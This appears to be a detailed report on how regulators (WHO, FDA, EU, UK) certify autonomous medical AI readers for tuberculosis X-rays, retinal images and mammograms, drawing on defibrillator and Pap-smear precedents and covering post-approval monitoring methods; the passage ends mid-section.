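Complaints are a poor substitute for the recordings because a bystander can report that a device stayed silent but has no way of knowing that "no shock advised" was wrong. Between January 2014 and August 2016, reports linked 19 deaths to Powerheart devices. Cardiac Science traced all of them to handling errors or damaged speakers, and none to a misread rhythm. But the stored recordings show that the same rhythm analysis sometimes failed to advise a shock for coarse fibrillation.

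Even studies of recordings can leave out important errors. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, assessed 3,144 decisions in 285 cardiac arrests attended by the Paris Fire Brigade. Three emergency physicians judged the rhythms. Overall sensitivity was 94.9%, and specificity was at least 99.3% for each type of rhythm. But the study included only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at its first analysis. This excluded anyone whose fibrillation the device missed at that point, so the true sensitivity of the first analysis could be lower than reported. The lead author works for the manufacturer.

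According to *Resuscitation with an AED*, downloading a defibrillator's recording is complicated, and the information does not always reach the ambulance crew or the hospital. In 11–13% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, that recording is the only evidence that the patient had a rhythm that needed a shock.

### A machine that cleared cervical smears

A cervical smear is a slide of cells that a trained screener searches under a microscope for signs of cancer or the changes that precede it. American laboratories had to screen only 10% of slides a second time, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, so many errors could go uncorrected. NeoPath first sold its AutoPap machine to re-examine slides that screeners had called negative. The FDA approved it for this quality-control use in September 1995, according to beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology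 Slide, Automated*.

NeoPath then applied to use the machine for the first screening. An FDA advisory panel turned the company down in September 1996, and NeoPath returned with prospective data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. In January 1998, the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*. The FDA approved the application that May, 23 months after receiving it.

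Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes the supporting trial as covering more than 25,000 slides from five clinical laboratories. The difference from 31,500 may be slides that dropped out of the analysis. AutoPap was more accurate overall than the laboratories' existing practice, with fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Unlike most of the retinal trials, this one compared the machine with the service it would partly replace.

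Under the FDA's approval text, reproduced by PubAnnotation, AutoPap may identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, and must select at least 15% of all successfully processed slides for a second manual review. For a laboratory with 100,000 such slides, people would do at least 90,000 readings: 75,000 first readings and 15,000 second readings. Reading every slide once and 10% of them again would take 110,000. If AutoPap's second review replaced that 10% repeat, the laboratory would save up to 18% of its readings, less than the 25% of slides that need no review.

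The second manual review is a sensible use of the machine's scores, but it can only apply to slides that a person has already read, so it catches the screeners' misses. The 25,000 slides that the machine cleared get no such check, which is the concern with autonomous reading. Scotland's retinal programme has the same gap.

AutoPap later gained approval for slides prepared with a method from another company, AutoCyte. NeoPath merged with AutoCyte in 1999, and the system continued under the name FocalPoint. Other manufacturers made narrower claims for their devices. Cytyc's *Imaging System*, which finds the parts of a slide most likely to matter, and Hologic's *ThinPrep® Integrated Imager* are intended only to assist in screening. An assistive claim is easier to prove and leaves responsibility with the laboratory, which may be why these companies did not try to clear slides without a human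 reading.

### Tests for people without training

A US law known as CLIA normally requires trained staff for laboratory testing but waives this for some simple tests. According to FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application*, tests that the agency has approved for home use qualify. Simple tests also qualify if they have "an insignificant risk of an erroneous result", either because the user is very unlikely to get a wrong answer or because performing the test wrongly poses no unreasonable risk of harm.

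The manufacturer first has to show that the test is simple. For example, the FDA suggests writing the instructions at a seventh-grade reading level. The manufacturer then lists everything that could go wrong, builds in safeguards, and checks them with flex studies, which run the test outside its normal conditions. For a blood test, an investigator might add too little blood, leave the kit in the heat or read the result too late. The test should still give the right result or give none. MedTech Dive mentions a test that locks the user out in unsuitable conditions.

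Finally, the manufacturer tests accuracy with the people who will use the product. Trained operators often run the studies for ordinary clearance, but the FDA wants waiver studies to use staff with little or no laboratory training, in the kind of place where they normally work. They should do the testing as part of their working day, when they are often doing several things at once. The company also has to show that untrained operators get consistent results. According to The Gray Sheet's *CLIA Guidance Allows Firms To Gain Waiver Through User Comparison Studies*, an early FDA draft asked for at least 300 untrained users, whose results had to match those of laboratory professionals.

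Testing a device with its intended users can still miss uncommon mistakes. Cardiac Science asked 122 people to use its three defibrillator models in a simulated emergency, and about 121 of them delivered a shock. But in 11 of the 19 deaths reported for the range, the user had put the pads on the patient without properly removing the liner. A mistake that happens once in every 1,000 rescues would probably not appear in a test with 122 volunteers.

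The waiver rules cover laboratory tests, not software that reads images, but the IDx-DR trial met one of their main requirements by using staff who had never photographed an eye. A flex study would also test deliberate mistakes, which the trial did not. Investigators could photograph the same eye twice, smear the lens, or leave the lights on, as some Thai clinics had to. For tuberculosis software, they could submit a child's X-ray or one taken from the side. The software should refuse these images, and the worst response would be a result of "clear". Such tests are cheap and need few patients, but they can't show how often the mistakes happen in practice.

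### How far the precedents apply

Software that looks for one disease resembles these devices because it answers one narrow question. ChestLink has a much broader task, since it must rule out every abnormality a radiologist would report before it clears a chest X-ray as normal. The record of defibrillators is therefore some reason to trust the certification of a diabetic retinopathy test, but very little reason to trust the certification of a program that reports normal X-rays.

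A clinic can also store every image that imaging software reads, but this record is less conclusive. Ventricular fibrillation is a pattern in the electrical recording, so experts who reread the recording can usually settle whether it was there. Experts who reread a photograph or an X-ray that software has cleared would still miss disease that the image doesn't show, such as the tuberculosis cases in the South African mobile programme whose X-rays looked normal to the radiologist.

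Another difficulty is that the Boston team had only a few thousand rhythms to read, far fewer than the X-rays the software cleared in Delhi.

Later tests expose some errors without any review. A woman whose pregnancy test was wrong will find out within weeks, and someone whose smear was wrongly cleared may have another in time to prevent cancer. Repeat screening can also expose errors by retinal software if patients return every year. People cleared at a tuberculosis screening camp may not have a second test until they are seriously ill.

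The precedents also differ in how often the software changes. Powerheart devices used the same rhythm analysis from 1999 to 2016, so recordings from old rescues still provide some evidence about the models on sale in 2018. CAD4TB has changed much more often, so data from its use go out of date sooner.

Defibrillators were not completely stable either. The FDA received about 72,000 adverse event reports about them between January 2005 and September 2014, and manufacturers began more than 100 recalls, according to ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016). Manufacturers objected that many reports concerned faults that self-tests had found before anyone needed the device. But according to the Federal Register, many recalls followed changes in design or manufacturing that companies did not have to report. In 2015 the agency moved defibrillators to its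 strictest form of approval, which requires companies to notify it of any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

Commenters had warned that the stricter process would raise prices and make a life-saving device harder to get, an argument that also applies to software for clinics without experts. The FDA replied that many manufacturers already had the necessary data. Cardiac Science, which had sold its defibrillators since 2003, received the new approval in December 2018. Its application relied on earlier trials and on recordings the devices had stored.

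## What certifying bodies require, and what is disputed

The American Heart Association's accuracy goals applied to every maker of automated defibrillators. But makers of autonomous readers face requirements that vary by authority, and the authorities disagree even on whether to compare the software with human readers.

| Authority | Evidence | Comparator | Operator | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
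| WHO (tuberculosis software, 2024 draft) | Accuracy against laboratory tests, from at least two WHO regions | At least three radiologists | Trained radiographer | Earlier WHO endorsement; digital X-rays of people aged 15 and over |
| United States (retinal software) | Accuracy and predictive values in the expected conditions of use | None required | Clinic staff, for whom the manufacturer must provide training | Prescription only; a protocol for judging changes |
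| European Union (Vara's certificate) | Clinical evidence that a notified body has assessed | Not public | Screening programme whose radiologists read the remaining images | Organised breast screening only |
| United Kingdom (proposal) | Would build up in stages | Not settled | Not settled | Awaiting the government's response |

Before it approves software, WHO asks for proof that a regulator or notified body has already authorised the version the manufacturer submits.

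### WHO: software that replaces a reader

WHO began work on its requirements with its *Request for Proposals* (2022), a tender for a contractor to write them. The draft that followed, *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024), applies to software that screens people for tuberculosis or helps decide which patients need further tests. It covers only software meant to replace a trained reader, as does the pilot assessment that opened in 2026.

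The software takes over only the radiologist's decision. WHO still expects a trained radiographer to take the X-ray, check its quality and look for implants and foreign objects. A programme whose X-ray operators have had a few hours' training would therefore not meet the conditions WHO had in mind, even if it bought a product from WHO's list.

Under the draft, a manufacturer should:

- measure accuracy on images that it did not use for training, with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis as the main reference standard;
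- have at least three radiologists read the same X-rays without seeing the software's result or the laboratory's;
- include data from at least two WHO regions, with enough people who have HIV, have had tuberculosis before or belong to other important groups;
- report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it recommends, and state whether some populations need a different one.

These demands address several weaknesses of the published tests on stored images, including thresholds that analysts picked after seeing the results. The manufacturer must also list the changes between versions and justify any use of data from an older version. The manufacturer should show that the software recognises images too poor to read, and that its operators, who are not radiologists, understand its results and warnings.

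Some of WHO's wording is loose. It says that manufacturers "should consider" at least one prospective field study with local staff, from recruitment to the decision on treatment, so a company could decide against one. With a justification, a manufacturer may also use a different reference standard, such as the output of another CAD product, in which case software that repeated that product's mistakes would be scored as correct.

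The draft is also inconsistent about the comparator. The main text calls for trained radiologists, but the annex on sample size calls for the typical readers who would do the work. In a district without a radiologist, the typical reader may be a clinical officer. Software that performs worse than three radiologists might still perform much better than that clinical officer, and comparing it only with radiologists would not show this.

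### How many patients WHO asks for

Under WHO's non-inferiority test, the manufacturer must show that its software is not worse than the radiologists by more than a set margin. It does not have to show that the software is as good as they are. The annex gives calculations for margins of 10 and 20 percentage points.

The number of people a study needs depends on the gap between the margin and the shortfall the planners expect from the software. If the margin is 10 points, increasing the expected shortfall from 1 point to 5 narrows the gap from 9 points to 5, and the study needs about three times as many people.

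The table compares WHO's recommended minimums with the annex's figures for a 10-point margin. The calculations assume that human readers are right 90% of the time, and give acceptable software a 90% chance of passing.

| Study | Recommended minimum | Needed for a 1-point shortfall | Needed for a 5-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images: people with tuberculosis | 760 | 257 | 758 |
| Stored images: people without tuberculosis | over 1,500 | 257 | 758 |
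| Prospective, clinic patients (10% have tuberculosis) | over 3,100 | 3,070 | 8,280 |
| Prospective, community screening (2% have tuberculosis) | over 15,350 | 15,350 | 41,900 |

WHO assumes a 5-point shortfall for its minimum of 760 cases, but only a 1-point shortfall for its prospective study minimums. It does not explain the difference. In its annex, WHO describes the 5-point shortfall as more realistic because clinics will not keep the threshold perfectly calibrated. With a 5-point shortfall, a screening study needs 41,900 people, or 84,800 if only 1% of them have tuberculosis.

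The figure of 1,500 people without tuberculosis matches none of the calculations exactly. It is about twice the number of cases, and it would be enough to test for a 5-point shortfall if the human readers had 70% specificity. But in the evidence behind WHO's 2021 guideline, human specificity was at most 63%. At 60% specificity, the annex gives a figure of 1,788 people.

WHO prefers prospective studies and accepts stored images as a supplement, but asks for more cases from the stored images. If the prevalence was 2%, about 307 of 15,350 people screened would have tuberculosis, fewer than half of 760.

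This inconsistency is a bigger problem for manufacturers than for patients. The statistical test limits the chance of passing software that is 10 points worse than the radiologists, whatever the size of the study. But a smaller study is more likely to fail acceptable software. Based on the annex's figures, a product that was truly 5 points worse would have only a slightly better than even chance of passing a 307-case study, instead of a 90% chance.

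Patients in subgroups face a greater risk. The annex's sample sizes are for a single population, and WHO leaves manufacturers to work out which subgroups need a sample of that size. If people with HIV made up 10% of those screened, a study would need about 153,500 participants to include 15,350 of them. No manufacturer is likely to run a study that large. A product could therefore be approved on good average results despite considerable doubt about how well it works for people with HIV or scarred lungs, for whom several products have done worse.

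### Approval without proof of value

WHO's assessment does not cover clinical utility, meaning whether the software improves care in a particular population. The draft leaves studies of utility to programme managers and health ministries. WHO considers these studies when it writes guidelines, but not when it decides whether to list a product.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 200 of whom have tuberculosis. Radiologists with a sensitivity of 90% would find 180 of them. Software 10 percentage points less sensitive, right at the margin, would find 160. Where radiologists already read the X-rays, buying that software would mean missing 20 more people. Where staff can only ask about a prolonged cough, which had a sensitivity of 29% in the sounder studies, they would find 58. Software that narrowly failed WHO's test could find nearly three times as many cases there as the existing service.

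False alarms could reverse the conclusion. Software with a specificity 10 points lower than the radiologists' would send an additional 980 healthy people for a laboratory test. According to the annex, health systems in poorer countries often cannot afford the extra testing, and screening programmes might do better to match the readers' specificity than their sensitivity.

It is reasonable for WHO to leave the assessment of value to ministries, because value depends on attendance, laboratories and existing staff, which WHO cannot measure in every district. But the ministries that most need the software are often the least able to pay for a study of its value. They may mistakenly treat a WHO listing as evidence of that value, which WHO did not assess.

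WHO's pilot assessment may apply different criteria from those in the 2024 draft. Eligible products must already have the endorsement of WHO's tuberculosis department. The obvious candidates are the six products that EATG reported had met WHO's performance standards in 2025. In April, WHO was still seeking outside reviewers through its *Call for Experts* (2026), with a deadline of 15 May. Each review would typically take four weeks.

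The Global Drug Facility, which supplies tuberculosis programmes, is already seeking CAD suppliers before the pilot has finished. It opened a call on 23 July, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). Companies that show by 31 December that they meet the facility's own quality and technical requirements can bid for future contracts.

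### The United States: a rule for retinal software

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category, retinal diagnostic software, and placed it in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* defines the category as prescription software. Every product in it must meet a list of special controls.

According to the eCFR, the manufacturer must test the product under the conditions in which clinics are likely to use it, and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. It must also provide a training programme on taking good images and test how the training affects users' performance. The analysis must include confidence intervals and may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without a good reason. The manufacturer also needs a protocol that defines how large a technical change must be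 to count as significant.

These controls suit an autonomous reader because they require the manufacturer to include the operator and the camera in its testing. They are more specific on this point than WHO's draft, but they set no minimum accuracy and do not require a comparison with eye doctors. A later product can enter the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, so in practice it is compared with another device. The process does not establish how many patients would have seen an eye doctor anyway.

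### The petition that the FDA refused

In 2026, a dispute over assistive software led the FDA to state its views on whether users notice errors. The Australian developer Harrison.ai had asked the agency to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review, in which a manufacturer shows substantial equivalence before selling a device. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the exemption would have let a company that already had a clearance study new products after launch instead of submitting each one for review.

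The proposal's safeguards would have required manufacturers to monitor performance, let users export the results, and supply the software only to sites that trained their staff. The main users would also have needed to know how to read the images without the software.

The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency did not accept an earlier clearance as evidence that a company could develop its next product well. The agency had examined all the applications it cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software.

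This is strong evidence for review before sale, since the problems were in applications that eventually succeeded. It does not show how many of the products would have harmed patients, because an application can include a flawed test of good software, and the reported figures do not separate flawed tests from flawed software.

The FDA also disagreed with the petition's argument that radiologists would readily notice, from the images or through routine testing, changes that made the software less safe. It reasoned that nobody may know the true state of a patient's disease until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. The agency gave the example of a screening mammogram, where a physician often cannot tell a correct flag from a false alarm without a biopsy.

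If a radiologist viewing the image cannot reliably recognise the software's errors, a nurse who cannot read the image is even less likely to do so. The FDA's reasoning therefore supports requiring more evidence before sale for autonomous readers than for assistive software. But it also weakens the case for a human check as a safeguard. Opponents of autonomous readers cannot consistently argue both that experts miss the software's errors and that an expert's presence makes the software safe. They can argue that an expert catches some errors, and a manufacturer could measure what share.

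The agency pointed companies to another way to update products faster, the predetermined change control plan. In it, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan in advance. WHO's draft recommends the same approach.

### Europe: certificates for unread images

European certification has gone further than the American retinal rule in one respect, because it covers software that clears images radiologists could have read. ChestLink, certified in 2022, and Vara, certified in September 2026, both do this.

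Vara's certificate covers only organised screening programmes, not women with symptoms. It does not require anyone to use the software in place of an expert. National guidelines determine whether this is allowed, and some still forbid it. The Next Web points out that guideline committees previously had no certified product of this kind to write rules about.

Outsiders can learn much less about these decisions than about the FDA's. The FDA's published summaries contain the counts needed to work out details such as how many patients with serious disease EyeArt could not grade. Vara has not named the notified body that assessed its software, and PRAIM, the study Vara cites, did not test leaving mammograms unread by a radiologist. The notified body may have seen better evidence, which a screening programme also needs to see when deciding whether to leave mammograms unread.

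The European Union's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk, and Article 14 will add a requirement that makers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed this requirement for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Vara's certificate therefore did not depend on it.

The article does not plainly require a person to check each result, so its effect on autonomous readers will depend on interpretation. Vara argues that its monitoring system, which returns a site to full human reading if performance moves outside set limits, provides the oversight the Act requires. If regulators accept this, human oversight will mean monitoring the software's overall performance rather than reviewing each patient's result.

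This arrangement could work in German breast screening, where radiologists are available to take over. In a clinic without a radiologist, the same safeguard could only switch the software off, which would leave patients with no reading. Regulators would then have to decide how poorly the software must perform before no reading is better.

### The United Kingdom: permission in stages

UK regulators have been more cautious, as their treatment of behold.ai showed. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations for a new framework on 10 September. It advised the government on accountability, clinical practice and the running of health services as well as on the devices.

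The commission proposed staged authorisation, in which regulators give a product limited permission at first and widen it as evidence accumulates. The government promised a separate, later response on how it and its partners would act on the recommendations.

A staged introduction suits autonomous readers because a hospital can count the software's misses while radiologists still read every image, which is also the reasoning behind Oxipit's plan for ChestLink. A regulator could require a certain number of double-read examinations, and publication of the misses, before it allowed radiologists to stop reading.

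This evidence will come from hospitals with radiologists. Their patients, X-ray machines and operators may differ from those in a clinic without one. Before a regulator extends permission to such a clinic, somebody should pay for remote experts to read the images taken there, or for laboratory tests on a sample of the people the software clears. Otherwise the regulator would be approving the final and riskiest stage on evidence from places where the software was easier to use safely.

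### The radiologists' objection

The main American objection to autonomous readers dates from 30 June 2020, when the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the FDA. Researchers and developers had suggested ways to authorise autonomous software at an FDA workshop on AI in imaging. In response, the societies' chairs, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, asked the agency to wait (ACR and RSNA, 2020).

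*ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* (Ridley) summarises their reasons. Software that works at one hospital often does badly at another, where the patients and scanners differ, and nobody had a dependable way to ensure that its performance would last. Software also lacks a physician's ability to use the context of a case and notice other diseases. The chairs argued that if developers wanted to remove physicians, the public needed assurance that the software was as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced. They thought this was "a long way off".

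According to *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020), the societies also asked in their letter for tests on varied data from many sites, labels listing the equipment on which the software had been validated, and long-term surveillance by the FDA. They wanted supervised software to be used more widely first, so that the agency could learn from it.

Much of this still holds. CAD4TB's best threshold still varies greatly between populations, and the surveillance that the societies asked for remains weak. Experience with supervised software has been less informative than the societies hoped, because even a study as large as PRAIM could not measure how many cancers the software would miss on its own.

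The demand that software be as safe as the physicians it replaces can only be applied where there are physicians to replace. It was fair in a letter about American radiology, but it offers no guidance for the tuberculosis van, where the software doesn't replace anyone.

Fleishon and Haffty did welcome one kind of autonomous software, programs that would look for signs of emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis in scans taken for other reasons and send the findings straight to the patient's care team. Radiologists often see these signs, but the findings get buried in the report and nobody follows them up. The societies were therefore willing to let software act alone where otherwise nothing would probably be done. Supporters of autonomous readers make the same argument about clinics without experts. The cases differ in that a radiologist still reads the American patient's scan for its main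 purpose.

### From "not yet" to "only with an expert"

In 2026, the ACR announced that its council had approved a practice parameter that extends its position to imaging AI in general, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The parameter recommends that only "qualified end-users" use the technology. The ACR defines these as licensed practitioners who can interpret the images without the software and judge whether its output is valid. These practitioners and their practices are responsible and liable for the care they give.

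The parameter also recommends that each practice test a product on its own patients before relying on it, monitor it afterwards and set up a governance group that includes a physician. The ACR is building an accreditation programme around such measures. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that the programme will start with ten pilot sites in 2027.

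A developer could in principle have met the 2020 conditions with better tests and surveillance, but no amount of evidence can meet the new one, because an autonomous reader by definition has no qualified user who interprets the image. The new condition is also nearly the opposite of the one in WHO's draft. The ACR wants software only where someone could read the image without it, whereas WHO will list tuberculosis software only if it is meant to replace that person.

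The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile because each body was considering different patients. The ACR wrote for American imaging practices, and states that its parameters are not inflexible rules or a legal standard of care. The positions would conflict if a regulator in a country with very few radiologists copied the American definition of a user into its own law.

Not all radiologists' organisations reject autonomy in principle. AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI* describes a joint statement written by a team led by the chair of the European Society of Radiology's board. The statement includes methods for assessing whether a tool is suitable "for possible autonomous function".

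The two American societies also responded differently to Harrison.ai's petition. RSNA (2026) opposed it and warned that radiology AI may fail silently, with failures appearing as missed findings or late diagnoses rather than a broken machine. It wanted the FDA to require change control plans and to let users as well as companies report problems. ACR (2026) took no firm position on whether the FDA should grant the exemption, but listed changes it would want, including compulsory participation in an independent national registry.

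The ACR's members pointed out that nobody pays American practices to validate or monitor AI, and that most practices, especially small ones, would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. A rural clinic with no radiologist would be in an even weaker position. Local checks cannot make up for weak certification in places that lack the staff to do them, whether in the United States or elsewhere.

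The ACR less convincingly proposed that if only qualified readers could use the exempted software, the FDA might drop the requirement to show that the software improves their reading, and rely on its accuracy alone. Experiments on automation bias have found that wrong suggestions mislead even very experienced radiologists, so a reader's qualifications can't replace testing how that reader performs with the software.

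### What developers and hospitals reply

To address slow regulation, Harrison.ai's petition proposed collecting more of the evidence after sale. Its strongest argument is that ordinary use reveals things that a premarket test cannot. The RSNA partly agrees, complaining that rules written for unchanging devices can prevent updates that would keep software accurate. But ordinary use rarely reveals the cases that an autonomous reader misses. The petition would also have let each company decide what monitoring its product needed, without giving the FDA a way to assess individual plans.

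Vara responds more directly to the 2020 objection that nobody could ensure lasting performance. It credits its certificate more to its monitoring than to the accuracy of its software. Its co-founder Stefan Bunk says the monitoring draws on seven years of following every case. So far the public has only the company's account of how well the monitoring works. If that account is accurate, the monitoring removes one of the radiologists' main reasons for waiting.

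Some hospital managers want to replace radiologists to save money. The chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" and make large savings if regulation allowed. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) also reports the executive's claim that AI is now better than people at finding breast cancer.

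Even if that claim is true, software that improves detection overall can still miss some cancers that radiologists would have found, as it did in the AITIC study. New York's patients already have radiologists, so the change could leave them worse off, and the savings would go first to the hospital. A regulator has good reason to ask for stronger evidence there than in places where scans would otherwise go unread.

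Both sides have money at stake, since radiologists are paid to read images and developers want to sell software that reads them more cheaply. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to counts of missed disease than to either side's confidence.

### Who took part in these discussions

The groups that responded to the FDA mostly represent people who already have experts. The RSNA has more than 52,000 members in 150 countries, and some of them must work where radiologists are scarce, but a district without a radiologist has none to represent it. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations including more than 200 health systems, strongly opposed the petition. The narrow range of respondents limits how far anyone can use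 the responses as evidence of what patients elsewhere would accept, though it is not a fault in the process, since the petition was about software for American radiologists.

The British commission consulted more widely. It held public deliberation events and sought out groups that officials seldom hear from, as well as professionals and companies. Participants called for people to check AI's results. This preference is understandable for British patients because the National Health Service employs radiologists. Without the check, patients would lose something they now have in return for a shorter wait or a lower cost.

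People in Delhi's slums or rural Lesotho face a different choice, and they would not necessarily give the British answer or the opposite one. They might accept software that misses one case in ten if the alternative is no X-ray reading at all. They might also prefer the government to pay for remote radiologists, even if results took a week, or to spend the money on nurses. Their answer would depend on how honestly the choice was explained to them. Consent would mean little from someone who believed, as one participant in Manila did, that the computer could detect every disease.

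A ministry could consult such people before it buys the software. It would need to tell them how many cases the software is likely to miss, what happens to those it flags, and what else the same money could provide. None of the four authorities requires this consultation for approval, and WHO's draft leaves ministries to judge the software's value.

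## Oversight after approval where no expert is on site

Certification relies on tests that end before most patients encounter the software. Afterwards, X-ray machines age, programmes move to new districts and manufacturers release new versions, and any of these can change how many cases the software misses. Yet only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

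Radiology departments normally look for errors by comparing one reader's reports with another's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, points out that these audits end once radiologists stop reporting the images, and that incident reports are too rare to replace them. A clinic without experts needs checks that can run with only a nurse, a laboratory and perhaps an internet connection.

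### Testing people the software has cleared

The most direct check is to give a random sample of cleared people an independent test, such as a laboratory test for tuberculosis. If a share *p* of cleared people have the disease, the chance that *n* tests are all negative is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. If all *n* tests are negative, the programme can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

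To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared people have tuberculosis, a programme needs about 3,000 tests, all negative. A clinic that examines 5,000 people a year and clears 90% of them would need eight months to do that many, even if it tested everyone it cleared. If it tested one in ten, it would need almost seven years, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software several times by then. A national programme could do this much more easily. In Delhi, 3,000 extra tests would have added about 18% to the laboratory's work.

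Even good software may fail such an audit. If 0.5 in 1,000 cleared people have the disease, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 tests will find no cases. Each case found raises the highest rate compatible with the results:

| Cases found in 3,000 tests | Upper limit per 1,000 cleared people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 |

A programme would need about 20,000 tests to have an 80% chance of proving that this software is within the limit. Laboratory errors also matter at such low rates. If the test gives a false positive for 1 in 1,000 healthy people, 3,000 tests will produce about three false positives, so the programme should confirm each positive with a second test.

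Pooling results from several clinics spreads the cost of testing but can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose 20 clinics each test 150 cleared people. At 19 clinics, 0.2 in 1,000 cleared people have tuberculosis, but at the last, which has a faulty X-ray machine, 10 in 1,000 do. The average is 0.7 in 1,000, well within the limit. The failing clinic's 150 tests have a 22% chance of finding no cases, and a single case may look like bad luck. Programmes should publish results by clinic and respond to even one case with more tests at the same clinic.

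Auditors can find more missed cases for the same money by testing more of the people who scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably most common. Auditors should still test some people with very low scores, since faulty equipment could give low scores to seriously ill people.

Laboratory testing is the best check for tuberculosis software because it doesn't require anyone who can read an X-ray. For retinal software, a programme could instead send a photographer with a wider-view camera to each clinic for a few weeks a year and have a reading centre grade the pictures. This would cost more per patient.

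### Remote reading of a sample

Sending stored images to a distant expert is cheaper than calling patients back. WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, describes an arrangement in which a person re-reads every X-ray the software scores as abnormal and 10% of those it scores as normal. Staff can send the images when the connection is good or ship them on a hard drive, because the audit does not delay anyone's result.

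The expert may also notice tumours, badly positioned patients and other problems that a tuberculosis test would not reveal, but will miss some of the same things the software misses.

Re-reading also finds few missed cases in a single clinic. A clinic that clears 4,500 people a year would send 450 X-rays for re-reading. If 1 in 1,000 cleared people have tuberculosis and the expert recognises half of the cases among those X-rays, the clinic will find one missed case every four or five years. A programme that clears 150,000 people a year would find seven or eight a year from 15,000 X-rays, which would take about 250 hours to read at one minute each.

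The expert auditor should not know which images the software cleared. Radiologists in the PRAIM study spent less time on mammograms tagged as normal, and auditors may do the same. Mixing in X-rays from people with confirmed tuberculosis would help keep auditors attentive and show how much disease they miss.

### Monitoring without knowing who is ill

Without an expert or a laboratory, a computer can track the share of people flagged, the distribution of scores, the share of images refused, and changes to the equipment. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of chest X-ray software, used cumulative sum charts. These add up the differences between the actual and expected number of flags, so a small but persistent change eventually pushes the total past a limit, even if no single day looks unusual. The study adjusted the expected number for patients'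 age and sex, but other differences between patients could still set off an alarm or hide a fault.

The main weakness is that the share of people flagged depends on three unknowns:

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of people examined who have the disease. The table gives four illustrative situations at one clinic.

| Situation | People with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Missed per 1,000 examined |
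|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 87% | 91% | 12.9% | 6.5 |
| More disease | 10% | 87% | 91% | 16.8% | 13 |
| More false alarms | 5% | 87% | 86.9% | 16.8% | 6.5 |
| Software worse at both | 5% | 60% | 89.6% | 12.9% | 20 |

A rise in the share flagged from 12.9% to 16.8% could mean that disease has doubled or that the software is faulty. Laboratory results for flagged people would help distinguish the two, because the share of positive tests rises when disease doubles (second row) and falls when the software is faulty (third row). In the last row, the share flagged doesn't change, although the software misses three times as many people with the disease. DeepHealth, which sells mammography software, saw that the share of mammograms its product called suspicious was stable for a year and concluded that the product had shown no significant drift. A stable share is reassuring, but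 it doesn't establish that the software was still finding the same cancers.

The share can change abruptly. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a Scottish study, tested a product called Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening examinations. The monthly share of women it would have recalled jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%, although Mia itself had not changed. The jump came at different times on four of the five X-ray machines, and the image files showed that each of the four had just received a software update.

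The radiologists who read the mammograms first kept recalling about the same share of women, which was good evidence that cancer had not suddenly become more common. A clinic without a radiologist would lack that comparison, but it could still notice that a jump coincided with a software update. Correcting the fault was harder, because the manufacturer set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software and needed mammograms from women with confirmed cancer to do so.

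Such differences between machines are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found that their image-processing versions and settings varied, though it did not measure the effect on AI. The University of St. Gallen describes a study of 22,673 mammograms in which one product's performance differed between three devices. Separate thresholds reduced the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third, but performance on one device remained poor. Every clinic should therefore log changes to its equipment and tell the manufacturer about them before using the software again.

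### Estimating accuracy without test results

Some recent methods try to estimate sensitivity from the software's own scores. Suppose the software flags 100 people, whose average probability of disease it puts at 40%, and clears 900, whose average it puts at 1%. If the probabilities are right, there are 40 cases among the flagged and 9 among the cleared, so sensitivity is 40 ÷ 49, or 82%.

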